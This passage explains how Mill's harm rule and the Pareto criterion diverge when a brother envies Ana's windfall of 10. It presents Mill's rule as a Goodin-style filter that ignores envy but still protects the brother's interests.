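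Mill's rule and the Pareto criterion can disagree when someone is envious. Mill's rule lets Ana take the windfall of 10 because her brother loses no money. The Pareto criterion doesn't count her windfall as an improvement, because he would rather she didn't have it. Mill's rule therefore works as a filter of the kind Goodin proposed, since it ignores the brother's envy but still protects his interests.
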